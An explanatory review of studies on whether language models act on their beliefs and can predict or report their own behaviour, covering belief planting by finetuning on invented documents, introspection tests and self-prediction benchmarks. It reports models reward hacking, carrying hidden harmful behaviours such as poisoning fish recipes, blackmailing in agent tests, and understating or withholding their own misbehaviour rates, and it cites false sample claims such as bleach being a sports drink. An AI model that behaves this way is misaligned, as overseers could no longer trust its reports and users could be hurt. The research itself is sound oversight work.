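Both Llama models followed their own beliefs much more closely after reading them, which suggests that they already had the relevant beliefs but didn't always apply them. Gemma stopped following its beliefs altogether. Reminding an agent of what it said might make it more predictable, but a developer would have to check that this works for the particular model.

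These correlations are unreliable because each comes from ranking only a few groups. A trait with two values, such as whether someone is a US citizen, can only give a correlation of 1 or −1. A slight change to the beliefs is unlikely to have moved Llama 3.1 8B from perfect agreement to mild disagreement.

The task also differs from the server example. A belief that older people tend to be generous isn't enough to predict what a particular 70-year-old will do, because that person also has an income, a family and a personality. The model has to weigh all of these when it plays, but the question covers only one. Mannekote and colleagues also had models forecast what they would send as a given character over six rounds, and the forecasts generally got worse for later rounds.

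### Measuring the gap

Counting the mismatches between what a model reports and what it does gives harmless and serious mismatches the same weight. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs and desires, and separates this from what it loses by not knowing enough.

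Suppose the server agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a backup exists. Deleting the folder is worth 10 points to it if there is a backup and 0 if not. Keeping the folder is worth 4 points with a backup and 8 without. The agent expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 points from deleting and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2 points from keeping. If it keeps the folder, the belief-action gap is the 7 − 5.2 = 1.8 points it gives up by its own estimate.

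If the agent could check for a backup before choosing, it would delete the folder when there was a backup and keep it when there wasn't. Its expected score would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 points, which is 2.4 points more than the 7 it could expect without checking. This 2.4-point gain is the value of knowing the state. Adding it to the 1.8 points by which the agent's choice falls short of 7 gives an expected regret of 4.2 points, the average gap between its choice and the best choice for the actual state.

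In symbols, let V(s, a) be the value to the agent of taking action a in state s, and let E be the average over states, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. For the chosen action a, the belief-action gap R and the value of knowing the state I are

R = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

I = E[max V(s, a′)] − max E[V(s, a′)]

where each maximum is over all available actions a′. The expected regret is R + I. An agent that always acts on its beliefs and desires has an R of zero, however little it knows.

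Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a maze drawn with text characters. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it was given the whole maze, reasoned in writing and moved one cell. The researchers trained small programs called probes on the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probes estimated the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers inferred its values by searching for the set of values, one for each state, that best explained its moves.

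The researchers compared its moves with the ones it made when they forced it to move without reasoning. These are the averages over 3,194 decisions:

| Quantity | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The numbers have no natural unit, and the researchers inferred separate values for the two conditions, so part of the fall could reflect a change of scale. Comparing the gap's share of the regret within each column avoids this problem. That share was 69% without reasoning and 46% after it, so reasoning seems to have brought the model's moves closer to its beliefs and values.

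The estimates behind these figures are weak. In states not seen in training, the probes identified the model's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, compared with 2.6% for guessing among the 39 open cells. The inferred values predicted 45.2% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. If a probe is off by one cell about where the model believes it is, a sensible move can look like a mistake. The gap also fell from 0.514 to 0.288 in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right, but the probes had trained on nearly all of those states. The study covers one small model in one maze, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

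### Walking into a wall

Okcu and colleagues excluded the model's own answers when measuring the gap and studied them separately. In three cases, the model tried to move into a wall. When they showed it the same maze again and asked whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes.

An observer who had asked the model about the wall would have predicted a different move. But each question went to a separate run of the model, and the question may have drawn attention to a cell that played no part in the choice of move. Someone who walks into a glass door might still answer correctly if asked whether a door is there. The three cases also came from a small set that the researchers chose mainly because it contained failures.

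The model's answers had little to do with its changes of mind. While it reasoned, the researchers repeatedly made it choose a move, to see which it currently preferred, and asked it about walls, the key and the door. In 682 cases where the preferred move changed, the accuracy of any of these answers changed only 14 times. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases all its answers were still correct. Still, the answers made it slightly easier to predict when the model was about to abandon a good move.

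The text the model had just written affected its choice of move much more. When the researchers added a sentence to its reasoning claiming that its second choice was correct, the model always switched to that move if it had previously given its first choice a probability below 70%. Even when that probability was 95% or more, it switched 62.5% of the time. An agent like this may know where the walls are and still let a stray sentence in its reasoning change its move.

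### From reasoning to decision

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in a game that resembles choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. A good strategy scores each machine by its average payout so far, plus a bonus if the player has rarely tried it. The model's written calculation identified the best-scoring machine in 89% of cases, but the model often chose a different one.

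Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that an apparent gap between what a model reports and what it does can come partly from misreading its decision. Models played poker and explained each move before making it. When a program searched the explanations for phrases such as "should raise", 26.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's moves seemed to contradict its decisions. But the program often picked the wrong option from sentences such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger". When the model had to state its decision on a separate line, only 0.7% of its moves contradicted it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 22.0% to 1.8%.

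Another experiment found a larger gap between the model's estimates and its decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote down its chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even by staying in the hand, and a rule to raise if the first was well above the second. In one hand, it put these chances at 42% and 16.7%. Under its rule, it clearly should have raised, but it only matched the current bet, explaining that its hand was marginal.

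Wang found 218 such mistakes, 217 of them on the cautious side. A model that couldn't compare two numbers would presumably have made mistakes in both directions. When instructed to apply the rule mechanically, the model made these mistakes in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%. DeepSeek-Reasoner, which was trained to reason at length, made them less often.

An observer who has seen enough of a model's decisions can allow for a one-sided error like this by assuming a higher decision threshold. The weaker models, for example, needed a stronger belief to accept a bet.

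### Planting a belief

All of these studies compare a model's beliefs with its actions, so a match might arise because something else influences both. A stronger test is to change the belief and see whether the action changes too. Researchers do this with synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model further on invented documents that treat a false claim as true.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to convince Llama 3.3 70B that, for example, people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They first described a world in which the claim was true, with supporting details and consequences. A language model then wrote news articles, textbooks, papers and other documents as if they came from that world. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of them, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so it would not bring up cakes in unrelated conversations.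 The documents did not show an assistant acting on the claim.

A model that repeats the false temperature may only have memorised a sentence, so the researchers also checked for three other signs of belief:

- The model uses the claim in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating what a bakery spends on maintenance.
- It defends the claim when someone challenges it, including over several turns of debate with another model.
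- Its activations treat the claim much as they treat true statements.

The training usually passed these tests when the false claim was plausible. The model acted on the claim in practical tasks, which is good evidence that a belief can cause actions unlike anything in the training documents. The training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. After training on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, the model used the false law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Its answer about the errors would not have reliably predicted how it solved physics problems.

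Writing the false claim into the instructions also changed what the model did in practical tasks, but the model often gave up the claim under pressure. The same behaviour in an ordinary task can therefore come from believing the claim or from only acting as if it were true. Smith and colleagues warn against assuming that a model believes a planted claim, and checking for a planted belief takes the same kind of evidence as checking for any other belief.

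A replication with Llama 3.3 70B shows how easily a test can mistake pretending to believe a claim for believing it. The replication used the false claim that honey spoils quickly and four common tests, which ask multiple-choice and open questions about the claim and have the model choose between the true and false versions. A model that had not been trained on the claim, but was told to pretend it was true, scored 100% on all four tests. It still scored close to 100% when further instructions cast doubt on the claim.

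The same replication then tested a claim that would be harmful to act on, that bleach is a good sports drink. A model that was only pretending to believe this was expected to stop when a user planned to drink bleach. The pretending model went along with the user only about 20% of the time, but the model trained on false documents did so even less. The document-trained model may not have learned the claim properly, since it also did badly on some of the ordinary tests. The result leaves open whether documents can plant such a belief, but it shows that a model whose pretence looks like belief on harmless questions can stop pretending when acting on the claim would hurt someone.

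Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, with a special tag before each document stating its fact. They then put new facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on a fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The original model scored low partly because it almost always cited the tag when it acted on a fact.

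The planted beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single fact, especially when a user pushed back. Still, words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up strongly in the original model's activations as it answered, but not in the trained model's. The researchers also rewarded the model for using facts without citing the tag, which raised its scores, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. A model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without coming to believe the tag's content.

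### Beliefs about the model itself

Training documents can also describe the model itself. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how developers score its work. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behaviour, but it became more or less common depending on their claims. Similarly, Anthropic found that training Claude on documents consistent with its constitution, the company's account of how Claude should behave, helped reduce misbehaviour in tests designed to tempt it. These effects may come from changes in desires as much as in beliefs, because a model trained on claims that Claude exploits flaws could become more inclined to do so.

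*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* separates what a model takes to be true from what it takes its own character to believe. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents that said Qwen3 holds a certain belief and made clear that the belief was false. One such belief concerned whether lipoic acid helps a particular enzyme work. They then asked the model what Qwen3 believes and, separately, asked it about the chemistry.

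After training, the model generally agreed that Qwen3 held the false belief. It also sometimes gave the false answer about the chemistry when its instructions said it was Qwen3. This happened less often when the instructions called it Claude or gave it no name, and most often when they told it to play Qwen3 as a role. The model was much less likely to adopt a false belief that could harm the user, such as one about when a toxic nickel compound can form. When the researchers put the documents in the model's context instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the belief but did not adopt it.

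The effect was not consistent. The model hardly adopted one harmless falsehood about haemoglobin, and it repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space just as often when it was called Claude. In a related experiment, the researchers taught the model facts from 2025 and told it that Qwen3's knowledge ended in October 2024. It refused to answer 5% of questions about those facts when it was called Qwen3 and 2% when it was called Claude. The researchers consider the overall result largely negative because they had thought it plausible that the model would follow its character's supposed beliefs much more closely. The name in the instructions may also have acted as a request to behave as the documents described.

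Even though the effect was only partial, asking the model what Qwen3 believes would often have led to a wrong prediction, because the model accepted the description of its character more readily than it acted on that description. Asking about the chemistry under another name could also have led to one, because the answer depended on which character the model was playing.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, changed models' beliefs about themselves without stating those beliefs. They drew on a psychotherapy theory that a few core beliefs about oneself shape how a person reacts to events. They trained ten open-weight models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version of a model was trained on about 343 reactions, all written from one of six core beliefs: being worthless, unlovable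 or incapable, and the opposites of these.

The researchers then gave the models situations with six possible replies, one for each belief, and recorded which reply each model assigned the highest probability. These situations covered topics that the training had not, such as how the model coped with a problem or why it thought something had happened. The share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7%. Training on neutral reactions did not have this effect. A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies explained only part of the increase.

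Some behaviour in unrelated tasks also changed. The table gives results from five sets of trained models and compares each negative belief with its opposite.

| Trained belief | Behaviour | Change compared with the opposite belief |
|---|---|---|
| Incapable | answers "I don't know" to factual questions | 6.8 to 15.8 points more often |
| Incapable | stops after hearing that an answer was wrong | 9.2 to 13.9 points more often |
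| Worthless | states a need of its own | 6.9 to 15.3 points less often |
| Unlovable | expects others to treat it badly | more often, but only slightly more than with the other negative beliefs |

Other behaviour did not follow the theory. The models' tendency to give up on hard problems depended on whether the belief was negative, not on which belief it was, and their readiness to conform didn't change. The models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions of money more often, although Wu and colleagues had predicted the opposite. A known belief can therefore predict some actions well and others not at all. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, training on political conversations likewise had less effect on less closely related questions, although it still influenced a practical task.

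The "I don't know" answers are a particular problem for belief reports because a model can give them even when it knows the answer. Without that option, the versions trained on "incapable" and "capable" answered about the same number of questions correctly. When the option was available, the "incapable" version chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both had answered correctly without it. If training gave the server agent a similar tone of self-doubt, it might say that it didn't know whether a backup existed, then act on what it had read in the logs.

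### Why stronger models look more coherent

In contrast to these failures, Smolin and Wilder could predict the decisions of highly capable models well from a single inferred belief. Differences in the models' capability may explain part of this contrast, since weaker models' choices followed their beliefs only loosely in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. Pal and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, Mannekote and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and the maze study used a model with 20 billion parameters. But Gemini 2.5 Pro bet perfectly on the coin and still often bet against its stated beliefs on real questions, so capability probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

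The tasks also differ. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the models judged one event, made one choice, and were often told the threshold. In the maze, a model had to work out where each move would lead, and in the trust game it had to combine many traits. In the betting task, the model saw other people's opinion just before it chose.

A third difference is how close a belief is to the decision threshold. Suppose again that a model's estimates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If their average is 30 points above the threshold, a new estimate will fall below it only about once in 700 times. If the average is 5 points above, this happens almost a third of the time. A forecaster's estimate may often be close to the market's, so its bets could frequently contradict its reported estimate even if the model always acts on its current belief. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds between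 5% and 33.3%, and many of their cases may have been further from the threshold.

The studies also count different things as failures. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best one for the stated belief, so any consistent bias counted against the model. Smolin and Wilder used a model's other decisions to learn how its choices relate to its beliefs. A model that always demanded better odds than it needed would therefore look irrational by the first method but predictable by the second. Smolin and Wilder also mainly measured whether predictions put cases in the right order, and a model can pass that test while using the wrong threshold. They treated each answer as a noisy sign of the underlying belief, whereas Pal and colleagues took the stated probability as the belief itself.

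To measure how much of the betting failure comes from a changed belief, one could ask the model for its probability again after it has seen the market's figure. If the new estimates match the bets, the model was acting on its beliefs and the first question came too early. If the bets still contradict the estimates, the model is not acting on its beliefs, and asking later would not improve the prediction.

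## Asking a model what it would do

An observer who only wants to know whether the server agent will delete the folder could ask it, "Would you delete it?" instead of asking about backups. Such a self-prediction could even account for habits that an expected-utility calculation leaves out, such as a reluctance to delete anything, as long as the agent knows it has them.

An honest agent may still be wrong about its own behaviour. Unlike a false belief about the backup, a false belief of this kind only misleads the observer. Suppose an agent sincerely believes that it never deletes customer records without asking, but does so in a third of cases. Its answer "I wouldn't" is honest, but an observer who relies on it will be wrong a third of the time.

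### Predicting a single answer

Much of the later work on self-prediction builds on *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave models hypothetical prompts and asked about a property of the answer they would give, such as its second word. They trained one model to predict its own answers, and trained a second model on the same data to predict the first model's answers. The first model's predictions were more accurate. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. They concluded that a model has privileged access to itself, meaning information that an outsider with the same data lacks.

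The model may get this information by starting to work out its answer and reading the property off the result, which the researchers call self-simulation. This would explain why the trained models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. A model can't compose a whole story in the single step that produces its next word. The models were also no better than outsiders at predicting whether a hint or a user's follow-up question would sway them, which is closer to what a safety observer wants to know.

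*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) repeated this training on four newer models, using 30,000 examples. It then tested whether the training also helped the models describe their general tendencies, such as which subjects they most often give in on when a user disagrees. The last column of the table gives the correlation between these descriptions and the models' behaviour.

| Model | Single answers: correct predictions before / after training | General tendencies: correlation before / after training |
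|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% / 73.6% | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% / 70.2% | 0.13 / 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% / 64.7% | 0.03 / −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% / 71.4% | 0.02 / 0.04 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 38% to 43% of the single-answer cases. The training clearly taught the models to predict single answers, but it barely improved their knowledge of how they tend to behave.

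### Self-knowledge or resemblance

A model might predict its own behaviour well only because no other model is as similar to it. If so, a second model with nearly the same training should predict that behaviour almost as well, and asking the model itself would add little. *Looking Inward* compared models that differed in many ways, so it could not rule out this explanation.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared each model's answers with the probabilities it gave to the sentences themselves. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) interprets the evidence so far as showing that models do predict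 themselves better than they predict other models, because each has access to the concepts it has learned. This would not require them to be aware of their own processing.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that introspection should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who learns they have a fever by reading a thermometer doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone else could read it too. In one experiment, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after writing a sentence they had been told to make crazy, and "low" after a factual one. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better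 than chance, and no better than they judged other models' temperatures.

A model can also seem to have access to its internal states when it is relying on the text it is reading. In one kind of experiment, researchers label texts using a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and have it predict the labels of new texts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

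Other recent results suggest that models have some self-knowledge. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models with no special training predicted their own outputs better on average than other models did (p = 0.021). They also had GPT-5.2 choose between two actions in moral dilemmas, with and without reasoning, and predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its snap choices were. The researchers did not compare these predictions with other models' predictions, so GPT-5.2 may have relied on general knowledge of the choices such reasoning usually leads to.

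*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations instead of predictions. A model's explanation of its answer gave more information about its behaviour than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. This held even for Gemma 3 models, which do not reason in writing before they answer. However, the other model always came from a different family, so an explanation from a more similar model might have been just as informative.

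A model can predict its own behaviour poorly even when it does so better than outsiders. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answers. In one case, adding a short misleading statement to an arithmetic problem changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models had predicted that their answer would stay the same.

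Training on such questions improved the models' overall scores, but a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, however, each had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour in one task. Zeng and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a programming problem was to call at least one function from a list of built-in functions. It answered 92%, reasoning that "max", which was on the list, was the usual choice for such a problem. Only one of its five solutions called any of the listed functions. Claude had described how programmers usually solve the problem and presented this as a prediction about itself.

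### A test that takes the self out of the question

Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations to measure how much of a model's description of itself is really about that model. Seven measure bias between demographic groups, misuse of tools under pressure, factual knowledge, giving in to a user who disagrees, exploiting a flawed scoring rule, lying under pressure, and harmful acts by agents, such as blackmail. The other two use a simulated airline help desk to measure how often an agent breaks the airline's rules and how often it passes a customer to a human. The twelve model entries are six small to mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which each count twice, once with reasoning and once without.

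Each evaluation covers several conditions. In the one about disagreement, a condition is a school subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user insisted on another. A prediction method gives a rate for every subject. It scores well if it gives higher rates for the subjects in which the model gives in more often, and it scores 0 if it gives the same rate for all of them. The researchers compared fifteen methods. They chose the settings on one part of the data and wrote down what they expected before scoring the rest. These are the main results:

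| Source of the prediction | Information available | Subject of the question | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | description of the situation | itself | 0.04 |
| The model | description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model | its own record in other conditions | itself | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | the same record | the model | 0.28 |
| The model | exact test items | itself | 0.24 |
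| The model | exact test items | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models | exact test items | themselves | 0.35 |
| Average behaviour of other models | their measured rates in the same conditions | none | 0.53 |

Giving the models more information improved the predictions, but asking them about themselves rather than about AI agents in general did not. When the models saw the exact test items, the two questions did about equally well, since the difference between 0.28 and 0.24 could be due to chance. The answers each model gave after seeing the items also had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of the other models. If the answers had contained much self-knowledge, they would have matched the model's own behaviour far better than that of the others.

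The average behaviour of other models was the best predictor, but it is available only in settings where someone has already tested those models. If an older or similar model has already worked in a setting, its record may be a better guide than the new model's prediction of its own behaviour.

These results can show self-knowledge only where models behave differently from one another. Models were roughly alike in factual knowledge, where only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, but the share was about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. The average behaviour of other models did not help predict this rule-breaking (correlation −0.09), but the models' predictions about themselves reached a correlation of only 0.11 when they were shown the test items. The airline test is a hard case because the models saw only the opening of a long interaction and may not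 have foreseen how the customer would behave.

The models may have been able to predict their own behaviour but withheld the prediction. To test this, the researchers borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. They had six models report how many of the behaviours on a list they would engage in, without identifying which. Comparing the totals for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour shows how common it is without requiring any model to report it directly. The totals contained no useful information about the models' behaviour. Asking models which of two situations was more likely to lead them to act worked better than the direct question, with a correlation of 0.22. This method helped most where the direct question had produced flat denials, so the models probably did withhold something, though it may have been only general knowledge about AI assistants.

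The frontier models' self-reports did not clearly predict their behaviour better than the smaller models' did. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was 0.02 higher for the frontier models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Where reasoning improved models' predictions about themselves, it improved their predictions about AI agents in general by at least as much.

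Blandfort and Pawar list several limits:

- They used only nine public evaluations and, at most, low-effort reasoning.
- Some frontier models never misbehaved in the agent tests, which left no variation to predict, and the study cannot tell whether they had recognised the tests.
- Three of the thirteen results that the researchers had specified in advance did not hold up on the final data.
- A single percentage may leave out what a model knows about when it would act.
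- The experiments cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

The score also measures only whether a model correctly predicts where it misbehaves more and where less, so a model could predict its overall rate of misbehaviour exactly and still score 0.

### A bias in the model's favour

The predicted overall rates were also wrong, mostly in the models' favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the test items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves than for AI agents in general.

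Part of the reason seems to be that "would you" prompts a model to state a policy. A model asked about itself often answers that it would not do such a thing and gives a rate of exactly 0%, but when asked about a typical assistant, it estimates how often the behaviour happens. In 27% of pairs of answers about the same test item, the model gave zero for itself and a higher figure for agents in general. The reverse occurred in 3%.

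Models' predictions of their own behaviour became less accurate when the description spelled out what the test measured. Given a vague description, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite predicted that it would exploit the flawed scoring rule 75% of the time on average. When the description explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to 0%. In the tests of blackmail and other harmful acts, models predicted rates close to zero for themselves even when shown the entire scenario, and these predictions were 33 percentage points too low on average.

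The difference between a model's answers about itself and about agents in general ranged from 6 to 32 points across the six harmful evaluations, so a fixed correction learned on one may be badly wrong on another. Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking the model about AI agents in general instead, while showing it the exact situation. The resulting rates were only 2 points too low on average, but they give little information about how the particular model differs from others.

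### A moving target

Developers might try to give a model self-knowledge by training it on records of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. They studied how much more readily a model endorses a behaviour when the question is worded so that endorsing it means saying "yes" rather than "no", a habit that varies a lot between models. Each model predicted its own habit better than before training.

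The training also changed the habit itself, by about 27 percentage points in Llama 3.3 70B, 12 in Qwen2.5 72B, 5 in Gemma 4 31B and 4 in DeepSeek V4 Flash. Suppose the server agent deletes a folder in 40% of cases, and its developers train it to say so. If the training lowers the rate to 25%, the agent's answer of 40% is out of date. A second round of training could teach it to say 25%, but might change its behaviour again. Its answer becomes reliable only if training it to report its current behaviour eventually stops changing that behaviour.

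Training can also make a model easier to predict without giving it any self-knowledge. After the training, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour in the bias evaluation rose by 0.22. But the correlation with other models' average behaviour also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical. Only the remaining 0.09 could be self-knowledge. For Gemma, the remainder was 0.29, but no model improved consistently on the other evaluations.

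In *Looking Inward*, by contrast, models' predictions changed along with their behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they have not tested. When a model predicts a single answer, the information it needs is already in the computation that would produce that answer, so training only has to teach the model to report it. A rate across many situations is not in any single computation, so the model can only memorise it, and the memorised figure does not change when the behaviour does.

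### Tendencies that models can report

Models can sometimes describe a tendency that nobody has described to them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and others trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices, without any text that named it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, cite this as evidence that models can describe such tendencies when asked explicitly. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features of a decision in randomly chosen proportions. One such model might give income twice as much weight as age when it assesses a loan. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without this training. Random weights are a good test because the models could not infer them from general knowledge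 about AI assistants.

These results need not conflict with those of *Strangers to Themselves*. Recognising a fondness for risk is much simpler than identifying which of 23 school subjects a model gives in on most often. The researchers had also deliberately trained the models to have one clear tendency, whereas most of a model's dispositions come from training that nobody designed to produce them. As Singh and colleagues note, Plunkett's models may have been reporting stored knowledge about themselves without observing their decisions as they made them. Such reports are still good enough for predicting a model's behaviour, as long as the stored knowledge stays true.

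Models are much worse at reporting a trained-in behaviour if it appears only in rare circumstances. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied models with hidden behaviours, including one that slipped a poisonous ingredient only into fish recipes. Such a model tends to answer general questions about itself with stock claims, such as that it is helpful and harmless. They found the activation pattern linked to the hidden behaviour and trained a small add-on that kept that pattern active while the model answered. With the add-on, the models reported each of the seven hidden behaviours at least some of the time.

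An earlier add-on, trained on a collection of other models, revealed some of these behaviours every time and others never. Where it failed, it described the wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. The newer method roughly halves the rate of such false reports but requires the data that produced the behaviour, which an outside observer rarely has. Its success suggests that a model has some self-knowledge that does not appear in its usual answers.

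### Why knowing the world is easier

A model can report its beliefs about the world without introspecting. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical account on which people answer "do I believe that it's raining?" by considering whether it is raining. Similarly, the server agent can report how likely it thinks a backup is by considering the evidence for one, as it would before deciding whether to delete the folder. Its decision depends on the belief it reports, which helps to explain why the best models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions so well.

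When an agent decides whether to delete a folder, it doesn't use its answer to the question "How often would you delete the folder?" It can therefore hold a false belief about how often it would delete the folder without ever acting differently because of it.

Training also teaches models much more about the world than about themselves. A model learns about servers from text about servers, but text about AI assistants mostly concerns other models or assistants in general, and much of it predates the model. Blandfort and Pawar point out that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. This would explain why models described themselves similarly, and why those descriptions fitted other models about equally well.

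*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on models' privileged access mixed. It describes experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Models have similarly used hints that researchers planted in their prompts, but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

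### Running the case instead of asking

An observer can put a copy of a model in a hypothetical situation and see what it does, which is impossible with a person. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared this with asking the model to imagine the situation. Christian and Mazor gave two models 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in versions that stated the person's race and gender. They also gave fresh copies of each model the same decisions without those details, to find out what it actually decides when it doesn't know them.

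The table shows how far the models' answers were from these blind answers, measured by the logarithm of the odds of saying "yes". A distance of 1.34 means the odds differed by a factor of about 4, and 5.46 means a factor of about 235.

| What the model received | Average distance for Qwen2.5 7B | Average distance for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Case with race and gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
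| The same, with an instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The same, followed by a version without them and an instruction to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

When the two models were asked what they would decide if they didn't know someone's race and gender, their answers were the worst predictions of what they actually decided without that information. Their predictions would have been more accurate if they had ignored the question and answered as usual. Both models are fairly old, and newer ones may do better, but the test is unusually clean because the true answer is available for every case.

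Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When the models tried to remove a person's gender from the prompt, GPT-4.1 left in gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of cases and Qwen in 65% to 78%. The models also sometimes sent the facts without the question. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer to a properly edited prompt, the models usually adopted it, which brought their answers closer to the blind ones than any other method did. In disputes between the user and someone else, however, GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when it sided with the user and 76% when it did not. Observers can avoid both problems by writing the prompt themselves and reading the copy's answer directly.

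This works well for a loan application, where the whole situation fits into a paragraph. When nobody can reproduce a setting exactly, the observer has to invent a similar one, which can also mislead. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write scenarios from a description of each test condition and ran the models on them. The average correlation between the models' behaviour in these scenarios and in the real tests was only 0.14, and it was 0.11 when GPT-5.5 could also see real test items.

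The invented scenarios did best for blackmail and other harmful acts by agents, with a correlation of 0.56 when GPT-5.5 worked from the description alone. The correlation fell to 0.27 when GPT-5.5 could see the original prompts. It then copied their form, such as an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave. In one scenario, which tested whether a model would let someone die, some models had acted harmfully in up to 85% of the original runs but behaved well in almost all of the copies. A simulation can look realistic and still lack the feature that drives the behaviour. The model may also recognise it as a test. Before trusting simulations of a new setting, an observer could check whether simulations built the same way reproduce the model's behaviour in settings where it is already known.
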